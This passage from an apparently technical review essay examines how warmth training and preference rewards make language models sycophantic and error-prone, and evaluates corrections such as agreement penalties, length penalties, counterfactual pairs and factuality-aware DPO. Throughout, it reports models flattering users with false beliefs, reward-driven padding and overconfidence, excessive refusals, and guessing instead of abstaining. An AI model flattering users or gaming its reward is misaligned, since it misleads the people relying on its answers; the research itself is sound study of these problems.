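These figures come from separate regressions, one of which puts the gap on plain questions at 6.8 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap. Warm models were therefore more sycophantic, and did especially badly with sad users, but a user's false belief added only about four points to a gap of about seven, so most of the gap was there even when the user had said nothing to agree with. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, one warm model apologised for an earlier mix-up, told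 the user they were absolutely right, and named John Swinney. Alex Salmond was the leader who resigned, and Swinney succeeded him.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to style, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and the multiple-choice exam MMLU, although the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, at 734 characters versus 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.

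The most important control was to train three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. According to the preprint, the team made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual mistakes from the first rewriting were probably in both sets. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it to be, also tended to raise its error rate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

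### Was it the warmth?

A cold style is not a neutral control for warmth, because its conciseness might improve accuracy by itself. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) therefore used the original answers as a control. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original answers and once with warm versions. On TruthfulQA, trivia and the medical questions, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original answers and 5.9 with the warm ones. They conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between old chat logs and factual tests, not warmth.

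This is a serious objection for small models, but less clearly so for large ones. The Oxford study ran the cold control only on its three largest models, which kept their accuracy after training on the same conversations. The one Oxford model that lost general knowledge was the 8-billion-parameter Llama that Shi and colleagues also used, and they trained it on about ten times as many conversations. Training a large model on the unmodified answers would help settle the matter, but neither team did this. A test of agreement with users' opinions couldn't settle it, because the three small models already chose the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time before this training.

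Another result in the same paper suggests that uniform warmth does make models more likely to contradict themselves under pressure, even though they keep their factual knowledge. When Shi and colleagues switched to training data that resembled the tests, uniformly warm answers changed TruthfulQA scores by two points at most. But scores fell by 9 to 23 points on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. A version with a tone suited to each task, such as firm for corrections and warm for distress, did better on MASK in all three models. I would not rely heavily on this result, though, because when the training data was the chat logs, the warm versions did better on MASK than the neutral ones.

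The warmth study involved no raters, so it provides evidence about the correlations in the calculation above, not the weights. If warm answers tend to be less accurate, a reward for warmth will lower accuracy unless the reward for truth makes up the difference. A reward for warmth is likely in practice, since users give higher ratings to advice that takes their side. But preference training usually rewards truth as well, which the warmth training did not, so the 7.4-point figure does not predict the effect of preference training. The closest test is a single run by Shi and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to reward a 7-billion-parameter model for empathy. The model's empathy rose, while its factual recall and its honesty on MASK fell.

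### More claims, more errors, more information

Longer answers contain more mistakes because they contain more claims. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with five claims has 0.25 errors on average and a 77% chance of having none. An answer with 20 claims has one error on average and only a 36% chance of having none. But it also has 19 true claims on average instead of 4.75, and the expected share of false claims is the same. The longer answer is therefore less truthful if we measure the number of errors or the chance of having none, but not if we measure the share of claims that are false.

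For a reader, the question is whether the next claim is worth having. If a true claim is worth 1 point and a false one costs c points, a claim with a probability q of being wrong helps on average only if

1 − q > c × q, or q < 1/(1 + c)

If a wrong claim does four times as much harm as a right one does good (c = 4), as perhaps in a list of sights in Lisbon, a claim is worth adding if its chance of being wrong is below 20%. With c = 19, perhaps for drug doses, the limit is 5%. A model that starts with the claims most likely to be right will eventually reach the limit. A reward for length still favors adding claims beyond that point, where they do more harm than good.

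Other measures can make length look harmless or even useful. In the warmth study, each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. That figure measures only whether the answer to one question was right, so it would miss a mistake elsewhere in the response. It also does not show that writing more made the answers better, though this is plausible. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the effect of a user's challenge depends on how much the model may write before it answers. When the model has room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can help it correct its own mistake.

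The correlation between length and truth can therefore be positive or negative. In the example with the false belief, a correlation of +0.2 would raise truth by 0.03 instead of leaving it unchanged, and a correlation of −0.2 would lower it by 0.03.

### Disagreeing with users who are right

A model can also fail by contradicting a user who is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and a model that answers 5. More seriously, a model might talk someone out of a correct medical decision.

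Most tests of sycophancy can't detect when a correction makes a model reject too many true claims. Suppose 70% of users' claims are true, and a model accepts 90% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones, so it misjudges 19% of all claims. A correction then makes it more sceptical of all claims, so that it accepts 70% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. A test made up of false claims would show that sycophancy had fallen by three-quarters, but the model now misjudges 24% of all claims because it rejects so many true ones.

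There is some evidence that reducing sycophancy also makes models less willing to accept correct information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted an answer endorsed by the user with how often they adopted one endorsed by a source described as reliable. In half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the endorsed answer was correct, so switching would help. The two rates were correlated, both across models and across methods for reducing sycophancy. A model may therefore defer less to users partly because it defers less to any source. *Room to Reconsider* cites an analysis in which reducing sycophancy by adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs also reduced agreement with users who were right.

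The side effect doesn't seem inevitable. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly and had the user hesitantly suggest the right answer. After training with the paper's method, which also made the models better at resisting wrong suggestions, a Mistral model accepted 64.8% of the correct suggestions and a Qwen model accepted 79.6%. Both figures were higher than for any other method tested, but the models still turned down about 35% and 20% of the correct suggestions, respectively.

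Users who bring evidence fare better than users who only bring an opinion. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) included about 54 conversations in which the user gives the model good reason to change its position, such as a verified message. None of the eight models tested ever refused to do so, even when told to put accuracy first.

### How far the conflict can be reduced

Models of similar ability differ in how sycophantic they are, so the relationship between truth and agreement is not fixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models the same 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 47.88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate by 21 percentage points in GPT-4o Mini but by only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus.

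The spread is so wide that flaws in the test probably don't explain all of it. However, another Claude model wrote the messages, which may have made it easier for Claude models to spot the false claims. None of the messages contained a valid claim, so the low rates show that a capable model can avoid endorsing false claims, but not whether it also agrees with valid ones.

*FIGS* tests for a different problem, coldness. In its 500 scenarios, a simulated user talks to a model over five exchanges and pushes back when it disagrees. An AI judge separately checks whether the model gave in or flattered, and whether it ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared about their feelings and choices. If a user believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so, the model should say that the earth is round and also acknowledge the humiliation.

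The models, all in use in September 2026, were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios that tested for sycophancy. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate, but it was also cold in 26% of the scenarios that tested for coldness. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27% and cold in only 1%, so a model can have a relatively low rate of sycophancy without being cold.

The researchers then changed the models' standing instructions. In one version, they told the models to prioritise accuracy. In another, they kept the rules about holding a position under pressure but also asked for proportionate warmth and attention to what the user had shared. The table gives failure rates for two of the models.

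| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The combined instructions cut sycophancy by more than half compared with the ordinary ones, without making either model colder. Much of the sycophancy under the ordinary instructions was therefore not needed for warmth. Reducing it further did conflict with warmth. When Gemini's sycophancy fell from 24.9% to 7.4%, its replies became cold in two-fifths of the scenarios that tested for coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the combined instructions by hand against their own scoring rules, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

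Training could change which answers a model can give, whereas instructions work with the answers it can already give. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. In terms of the calculation, such examples would weaken the negative correlation between warmth and truth, so rewarding warmth would reduce accuracy less. They did not test this. Shi and colleagues tried an adaptive tone, which is only a partial substitute. It made all three of their small models more resistant to sycophancy, but even the best one sided with the user about 90% of the time.

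## Correcting the reward for flattery, length and style

When a reward favours flattery or padding, the simplest correction is to subtract points for the unwanted feature. Developers can also change the comparisons that the reward model learns from, or separate style from quality inside the reward model. These methods often reduce the bias they target, but researchers have rarely checked what else changes in the trained model.

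### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. They require that, on a prompt containing a false belief, the trained model agrees no more often than the starting model did. Many policies meet this condition, including the starting model itself, so they choose the one closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to what ordinary training would produce. They prove that developers can obtain this policy by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

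λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)}

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(β × reward) for agreeing and correcting answers. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by exp(−βλ), which lowers m₁ to m₀, so the share of agreeing answers stays the same as before training. If m₁ is already below m₀, training reduces agreement without a penalty, so the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than every correction, so the ratio m₁/m₀ is exp(0.2β) and λ is 0.2 for any β. With β = 5, training without the penalty raised agreement from 40% to 64%. Adding the penalty keeps it at 40%.

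When rewards vary, the right penalty also depends on β. In the earlier example with a rare, very persuasive kind of agreement, corrections score higher on average, and with β = 1 the penalty is zero. With β = 10, agreement would rise from 40% to 95% without a penalty, and preventing that rise takes a penalty of 0.34. Even then, the penalty controls only how often the model agrees, and almost all the remaining agreeing answers would be the very persuasive kind.

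Calculating a penalty for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps the average rate of agreement constant, but the rate on individual prompts can still change. Suppose a model initially agrees 40% of the time on each of two prompts, and agreement earns 0.4 points more than disagreement on the first prompt but the same reward on the second. With β = 5, a shared penalty of about 0.22 keeps the average at 40%, but the model agrees 62% of the time on the first prompt and 18% on the second.

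Developers also have to know which prompts contain a false belief, since a penalty on all agreement would punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. They also need a way to detect agreement, such as an AI judge or a small classifier. Shapira and colleagues warn that soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality, and that a policy trained against a detector may exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not test their penalty in training. The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so it would leave in place any that the model learned in the supervised stage.

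Papadatos and Freedman tested a similar penalty using a linear probe, a direction in a model's internal activity that separates sycophantic answers from others. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, they used the probe to score each answer for sycophancy and subtracted a fixed multiple of that score from the reward. They then used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, to choose feedback on 300 poems. With the reward model UltraRM, the chosen feedback became more sycophantic as N grew, but with the penalty it became less so. Another reward model, Starling-RM, already reduced sycophancy without the penalty. The experiment measured only sycophancy, so the penalty might also have suppressed deserved praise.

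### Changing the comparisons

Another approach is to correct the data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, first measured how far reward models differ from people on five features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite one answer to each of 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any other effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair.

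Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. The researchers call this disagreement miscalibration, although it doesn't involve stated probabilities. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favored much more than people did. It was lowest for lists, because both the models and people favored them. AI judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

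The training data contained some of the same preferences in a weaker form. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, an answer with a list beat one without a list 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. To counteract such patterns, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs and ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

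Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from two features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

With only 100 pairs per feature, the three smaller changes may be partly due to chance. The increase for sycophancy is not necessarily a failure, because the reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the new data pushed them further in that direction. The researchers call this overcorrection, as would anyone who wants a reward model to match human taste, but someone who wants less flattery might welcome it. The questions in this part of the test were about opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, so the results provide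 little evidence about false beliefs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected reward models. Kim, Oh and Lee trained one against a reward model corrected for length with a related method, according to *Reward Bias Substitution*. After PPO, their 3-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected win rate of 37.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.0% for a model trained against the uncorrected reward model, and it gave shorter answers.

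Developers can also keep the existing pairs and change how much each one counts. *Patterning in Practice* estimates how giving more weight to a pair would affect a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, the benchmark that varies length and Markdown separately from correctness. It then calculates the weights that should produce a desired change and retrains the reward model with them. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, where the correct answer does.

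This loss matters less than it appears to, because a reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on both, and the method reduced the gap between them from 45 points to 17. But overall accuracy did not improve, so the reward model relied less on style without getting better at recognising correct answers. The target and the test also both came from RM-Bench, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points.

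### Separating style from quality

ODIN, a reward-model design from 2024, produces two scores instead of one. Training pushes the first score to follow length and the second to be independent of it. Developers then discard the first and train the policy against the second. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that this design nearly eliminated the second score's correlation with length on preference data. Policies trained against that score also did better than policies trained against ordinary reward models that gave answers of the same length.

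Later teams had less success with ODIN. In one comparison, its policy won 28% of the time against the ordinary policy and lost 31%, though the researchers compared the two after equal training rather than at equal length. In another, the ODIN policy did worse than the model it started from, so that training run may have failed. The first of these teams then kept the length score but varied its weight by prompt. This version won 37% of the time and lost 28%, with answers about 13% shorter. Length may therefore be worth rewarding on some prompts.

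DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the loss. In the ideal case, this produces the same policy as subtracting a fixed number of points per token from the reward, just as the agreement penalty subtracts points for agreement. Answers became shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings, length still explained 19–37% of the variation in DPO's implied reward across new answers from the trained models. On one summarisation task with a weak drift penalty, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues did not consider this drop significant, but *Reward Bias Substitution* estimates that it was. Each setting had only one training run.

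Fein and colleagues correct a trained reward model without retraining it. They average its internal activity over long correct answers and over short ones, take the difference as the direction for length, and remove that component before the model computes its score. The method also worked for expressions of uncertainty. Before the correction, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, the models still scored the direct version higher when they could identify the correct answer, but scored the hedged version higher when they couldn't.

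The method failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues used questions that the reward models could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this only by making other behaviour worse, such as by lowering agreement with correct suggestions. These reward models seem to use much of the same internal signal for agreeing with the user and for being right. Papadatos and Freedman's probe may have had the same problem, but they did not measure agreement with users who were right.

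Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, target individual neurons instead. They find the neurons whose activity most closely follows length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt, and set those neurons, less than 2% of the total, to their median activity. To test the effect on a policy, they use a corrected reward model with 2 billion parameters to label comparisons and train Llama 3 8B on them with DPO. The table uses AlpacaEval 2 to compare this method with a simple penalty per character.

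| Reward model used for labelling | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 32.1% | 26.1% | 1,968 |
| Uncorrected | 47.5% | 37.5% | 2,193 |
| With length penalty | 40.2% | 44.5% | 1,571 |
| With fixed neurons | 50.1% | 41.9% | 2,201 |

Fixing the neurons raised both win rates, but the answers were as long as before. The correction may have improved the labels in some other way without removing much of the preference for length. When the team trained Gemma 2 9B with the same reward model, the correction slightly lowered the ordinary win rate. GPT-4 Turbo judged all these comparisons, and it has its own preferences for style.

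### A length penalty that cost accuracy

A correction can reduce the bias it targets and still make a model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with the simplest length penalty. The team trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small, already fine-tuned model, with GRPO and a leading public reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and repeated each run four times. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where each model had to write its own answers and state its confidence in them.

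| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by a sixth, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while the model became slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these effects. Training without a penalty produced none of them, so the penalty was the cause. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy of 29% to 52%.

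The researchers call this reward bias substitution, because optimisation shifts to another unwanted feature once the reward for the first is gone. They suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that sound sure. Earlier work by Leng and colleagues supports the second suggestion. But confidence rose only slightly. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 points came from lost accuracy. The experiment does not explain why the model got so many more trivia questions wrong. The team did not measure whether the model refused more often, or whether its training depended more on the reward for confidence than before.

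The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a test of the same kind of penalty on three other models with a different reward model. The win rate in that test still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals. That team gave examples of the refusals but did not compare their frequency with that of an unpenalised model. Bias substitution is therefore a demonstrated risk, but nobody has established how often it happens.

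A length penalty could also reward sycophancy. The researchers reanalysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users thought the poster had behaved badly. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for differences between models and posts. This may be because a model can endorse someone in a sentence but has to explain an objection. However, when the models gave separate one-word verdicts on the same posts, siding with the poster was not reliably linked to the length of the full answers. The data are also observational, and in the training experiment the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned correct answers.

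### Why benchmarks can miss the change

Most benchmarks for reward models use a fixed set of answers. They can show whether a corrected reward model still favours the longer of two answers, but not which answers a policy will give once training no longer rewards length. That depends on which qualities occur together in the policy's own answers.

Suppose a reward gives equal weight to length, confidence and truth, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correction removes the weight on length. By the calculation in the previous section, each quality then changes, compared with training on the original reward, by −β times its covariance with length in the starting model's answers. The table shows four starting models with β = 1.

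| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with truth | Change in confidence | Change in truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the correction works as intended. In the second, the model becomes more truthful but also more confident. The third row shows harmful substitution, and in the fourth, the correction removes a reward that had been encouraging truthfulness. A benchmark gives the same score in all four cases because the reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses a similar construction to prove that no score based only on fixed answers can distinguish these outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

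The proof depends on the test answers coming from somewhere other than the starting model, as they usually do. If the starting model did produce them, a developer who knows β can estimate the result of training by giving each answer a weight of exp(β × reward). The estimate will be poor if training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

Accuracy scores also don't reflect changes in the size of rewards. If a correction halves every gap between rewards, the reward model still ranks every pair the same way, but training against it has the same effect as halving β. A policy might then improve or get worse only because the optimisation was weaker.

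The paper recommends using the corrected reward in best-of-N sampling or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families. Developers should measure correctness and at least the changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report how much the spread of reward scores changed. If quality falls, repeating the test with a weaker correction can show whether the original correction was too strong. Passing these tests would rule out substitution only among the features measured.

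### What happens outside the benchmark

A popular correction for length fits a curve of reward against length across many answers and subtracts the curve from the scores. In the tests in *Reward Bias Substitution*, this cut the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to different prompts were pooled. That figure is misleading for best-of-N sampling, which compares only answers to the same prompt. Among those, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The corrected reward models picked answers that won between 48% and 51% of the time against the original models' picks.

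The method by Fein and colleagues did somewhat better in the same test, winning 51–54% of the time with four of the reward models and 46% with the fifth. The two papers share three authors, who did not tune the rival method beyond its standard settings. That method's developers had reported gains of 7 to 9.5 points in length-corrected win rate after DPO.

Shinoda and colleagues also tried the rival method on a reward model with a strong preference for style. The model's accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the correct answer is the plainer one, but fell from 88% to 60% on the easy ones. Its overall accuracy barely changed.

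*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 papers on correcting preference-based training. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the survey team's own tests. Another twelve report better results from the resulting policy but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the confidence of a policy's answers, the feature that changed in the team's own experiment. These gaps in the evidence do not show that the corrections failed, and some of the twelve improvements may well be real.

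Researchers have tested five of the corrections described here on trained policies: ODIN, length-penalised DPO, the length-focused counterfactual pairs, the fixed neurons and the plain length penalty. They have tested the sycophancy probe and the method by Fein and colleagues only through best-of-N sampling, and the reweighted data and the counterfactual pairs by Bharadwaj and colleagues only on reward models. Corrections for length have therefore been tested much more than corrections for flattery. None of these experiments trained a policy with a penalty for agreement and then checked whether it still agreed with users who were right.

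## Rewarding factual accuracy directly

Developers can reward accuracy directly by checking the facts in two answers and preferring the more accurate one, whichever answer people would like better. This gives the model an incentive to be accurate, which removing a reward for length or flattery does not. Because checking facts by hand is slow, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) automates it. The paper reports that professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one short biography written by a model.

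### Choosing the answer with fewer errors

Tian and colleagues had a language model write ten biographies of the same person. GPT-3.5 split each one into individual claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951", and a small fact-checking model compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia article. A biography's score was the share of its claims that the article supported. In each of the 45 possible pairs, the higher-scoring biography became the preferred answer for DPO.

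A second version needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, the language model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. This works to the extent that a model's answers vary more when it hasn't learned the fact. But the score measures consistency, so a model that said in all 20 answers that people use only ten per cent of their brains would get a perfect score for that myth.

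The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The last row is Meta's chat version, trained on human preferences.

| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical answers: right | Medical answers: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, Wikipedia check | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
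| DPO, consistency check | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

With the Wikipedia check, errors fell by half or more and the number of correct claims rose. That number could have fallen instead, because an answer with one safe claim scores higher than an answer with 19 correct claims and one wrong one. With the consistency check, the number of correct claims fell slightly.

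Similar software scored the answers in training and in testing, so the model might have learned to exploit the software's mistakes. To check, the team paid people to count errors in answers from an earlier Llama model. By their count, the accuracy of biographies rose from 58% to 85%, about as much as the automatic score. The accuracy of medical answers rose by 18 percentage points, while the automatic score rose by 27. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but the automatic score overstated it for medical answers.

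The tuned models also wrote in simpler sentences and sounded less conversational, and some of their biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

### How ordinary preference tuning adds false claims

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied how rewarding general helpfulness in training affects factual accuracy. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human-written answers, then trained it with DPO, using the model itself to judge how well each answer followed the instructions. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the model before DPO 73% of the time. Its biographies were 22% longer and averaged 24.6 correct claims, up from 21.1, but false claims also rose, from 26.8 to 35.0.

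The average share of claims that were correct fell only from 44.7% to 42.3%. On another set of factual prompts, the share rose, but so did the number of false claims per answer. Most of the extra errors therefore came from answers making more claims. How bad that is depends on how harmful a false claim is compared with how useful a true one is.

DPO on factual pairs alone cut false claims to 23.9 per biography, but the model won only 41% of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model. The team's full method uses both kinds of pair, adding the factual ones only for prompts that need facts. It also changes the supervised stage, so that for such prompts the model is trained on its own earlier answers instead of human ones. The final model won 51% of comparisons and made 28.5 false claims per biography, fewer than the ordinary DPO model but more than the supervised model before preference tuning.

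A smaller experiment helps explain why the model's own answers are useful for training. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model made 22.0 false claims per biography, or 15.9 when it could look things up. Training it to prefer the looked-up biographies to its unaided ones raised its errors to 34.9. The preferred biographies contained facts the model didn't have, so it apparently learned to write as if it had them, much as Schulman had warned about imitation. When both answers in each pair were the model's own unaided work, training reduced its errors to 20.7.

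### Correcting pairs that reward the false answer

Developers who already have preference data can check it for pairs where the preferred answer is less accurate than the rejected one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, January 2026) describes F-DPO, a method that labels every answer as factual or hallucinated. It swaps the preferred and rejected answers when only the preferred one is hallucinated.

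It also adds a margin to pairs where only the preferred answer is factual. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For these pairs the loss becomes

−log σ(c × (m − λ))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and λ is the margin, which the team set to 100. The factor c is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The paper calls it β, but it is 1/β in the notation of the earlier sections. Ordinary DPO has λ = 0, and its updates weaken as m grows. With c = 0.1, a common setting, the update at m = 50 has less than 1% of its maximum strength. With the margin it still has more than 99%, so the model continues to learn from these pairs long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped.

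The training set had 45,000 pairs. Many came from an existing preference dataset, and the team made others by having a language model add two or three plausible errors to a correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the factuality labels. It also scored each answer in the evaluation from 0 to 10, and any score below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers on prompts held out from the same data and on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts.

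| Model | Held-out: before | Held-out: ordinary DPO | Held-out: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
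| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

On the held-out prompts, ordinary DPO increased hallucinations in five of the seven models, while F-DPO reduced them in six. Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from the margin. For Qwen3 8B, the hallucination rate was 30.2% with ordinary DPO, 28.0% with swapping alone, 15.0% with the margin alone, and 8.4% with both.

Qwen3 8B's rate fell sharply on the held-out prompts but rose slightly on AlpacaEval. The held-out prompts may have exposed some other weakness in the starting model, since the judge also rated 49% of its answers to them unhelpful, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval.

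The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also seems to have scored answers on more than factual accuracy. In one published example, a model complied with a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The judge gave a refusal 9 out of 10 for factuality but gave this answer 1, because it promoted illegal and unethical acts. The scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but some of the measured fall in hallucination may be a rise in refusals. A test with fixed reference answers avoids this problem. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, F-DPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

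F-DPO labels whole answers, but a preferred answer may contain a false sentence. *Mask-DPO* (2025) checks each sentence and trains the model only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

### When it pays to say "I don't know"

Sometimes the most truthful thing a model can do is decline to answer. Whether the reward favors guessing instead depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −k, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 75% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 9. If k is zero, guessing scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right.

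*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to explain why models still invent facts after years of work on the problem. Some errors begin when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen a person's birthday only once can hardly tell it from a wrong date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that a model trained only to predict text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

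Such a model could later learn to abstain, but most tests discourage it. For example, two models might each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. Under ordinary grading, the guesser scores 64 and the model that abstains scores 60. If each wrong answer loses k = 3 points, the model that abstains still scores 60, but the guesser scores −44 because it got 36 questions wrong.

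Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth can give partial credit, though its scoring guide may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with invented details. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They want existing benchmarks to state the penalty in the question, so that a model knows how sure it has to be. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

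The arithmetic is correct. The claim that benchmark scores keep developers from training models to abstain is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by training a model under different scoring rules.

### Training models to abstain

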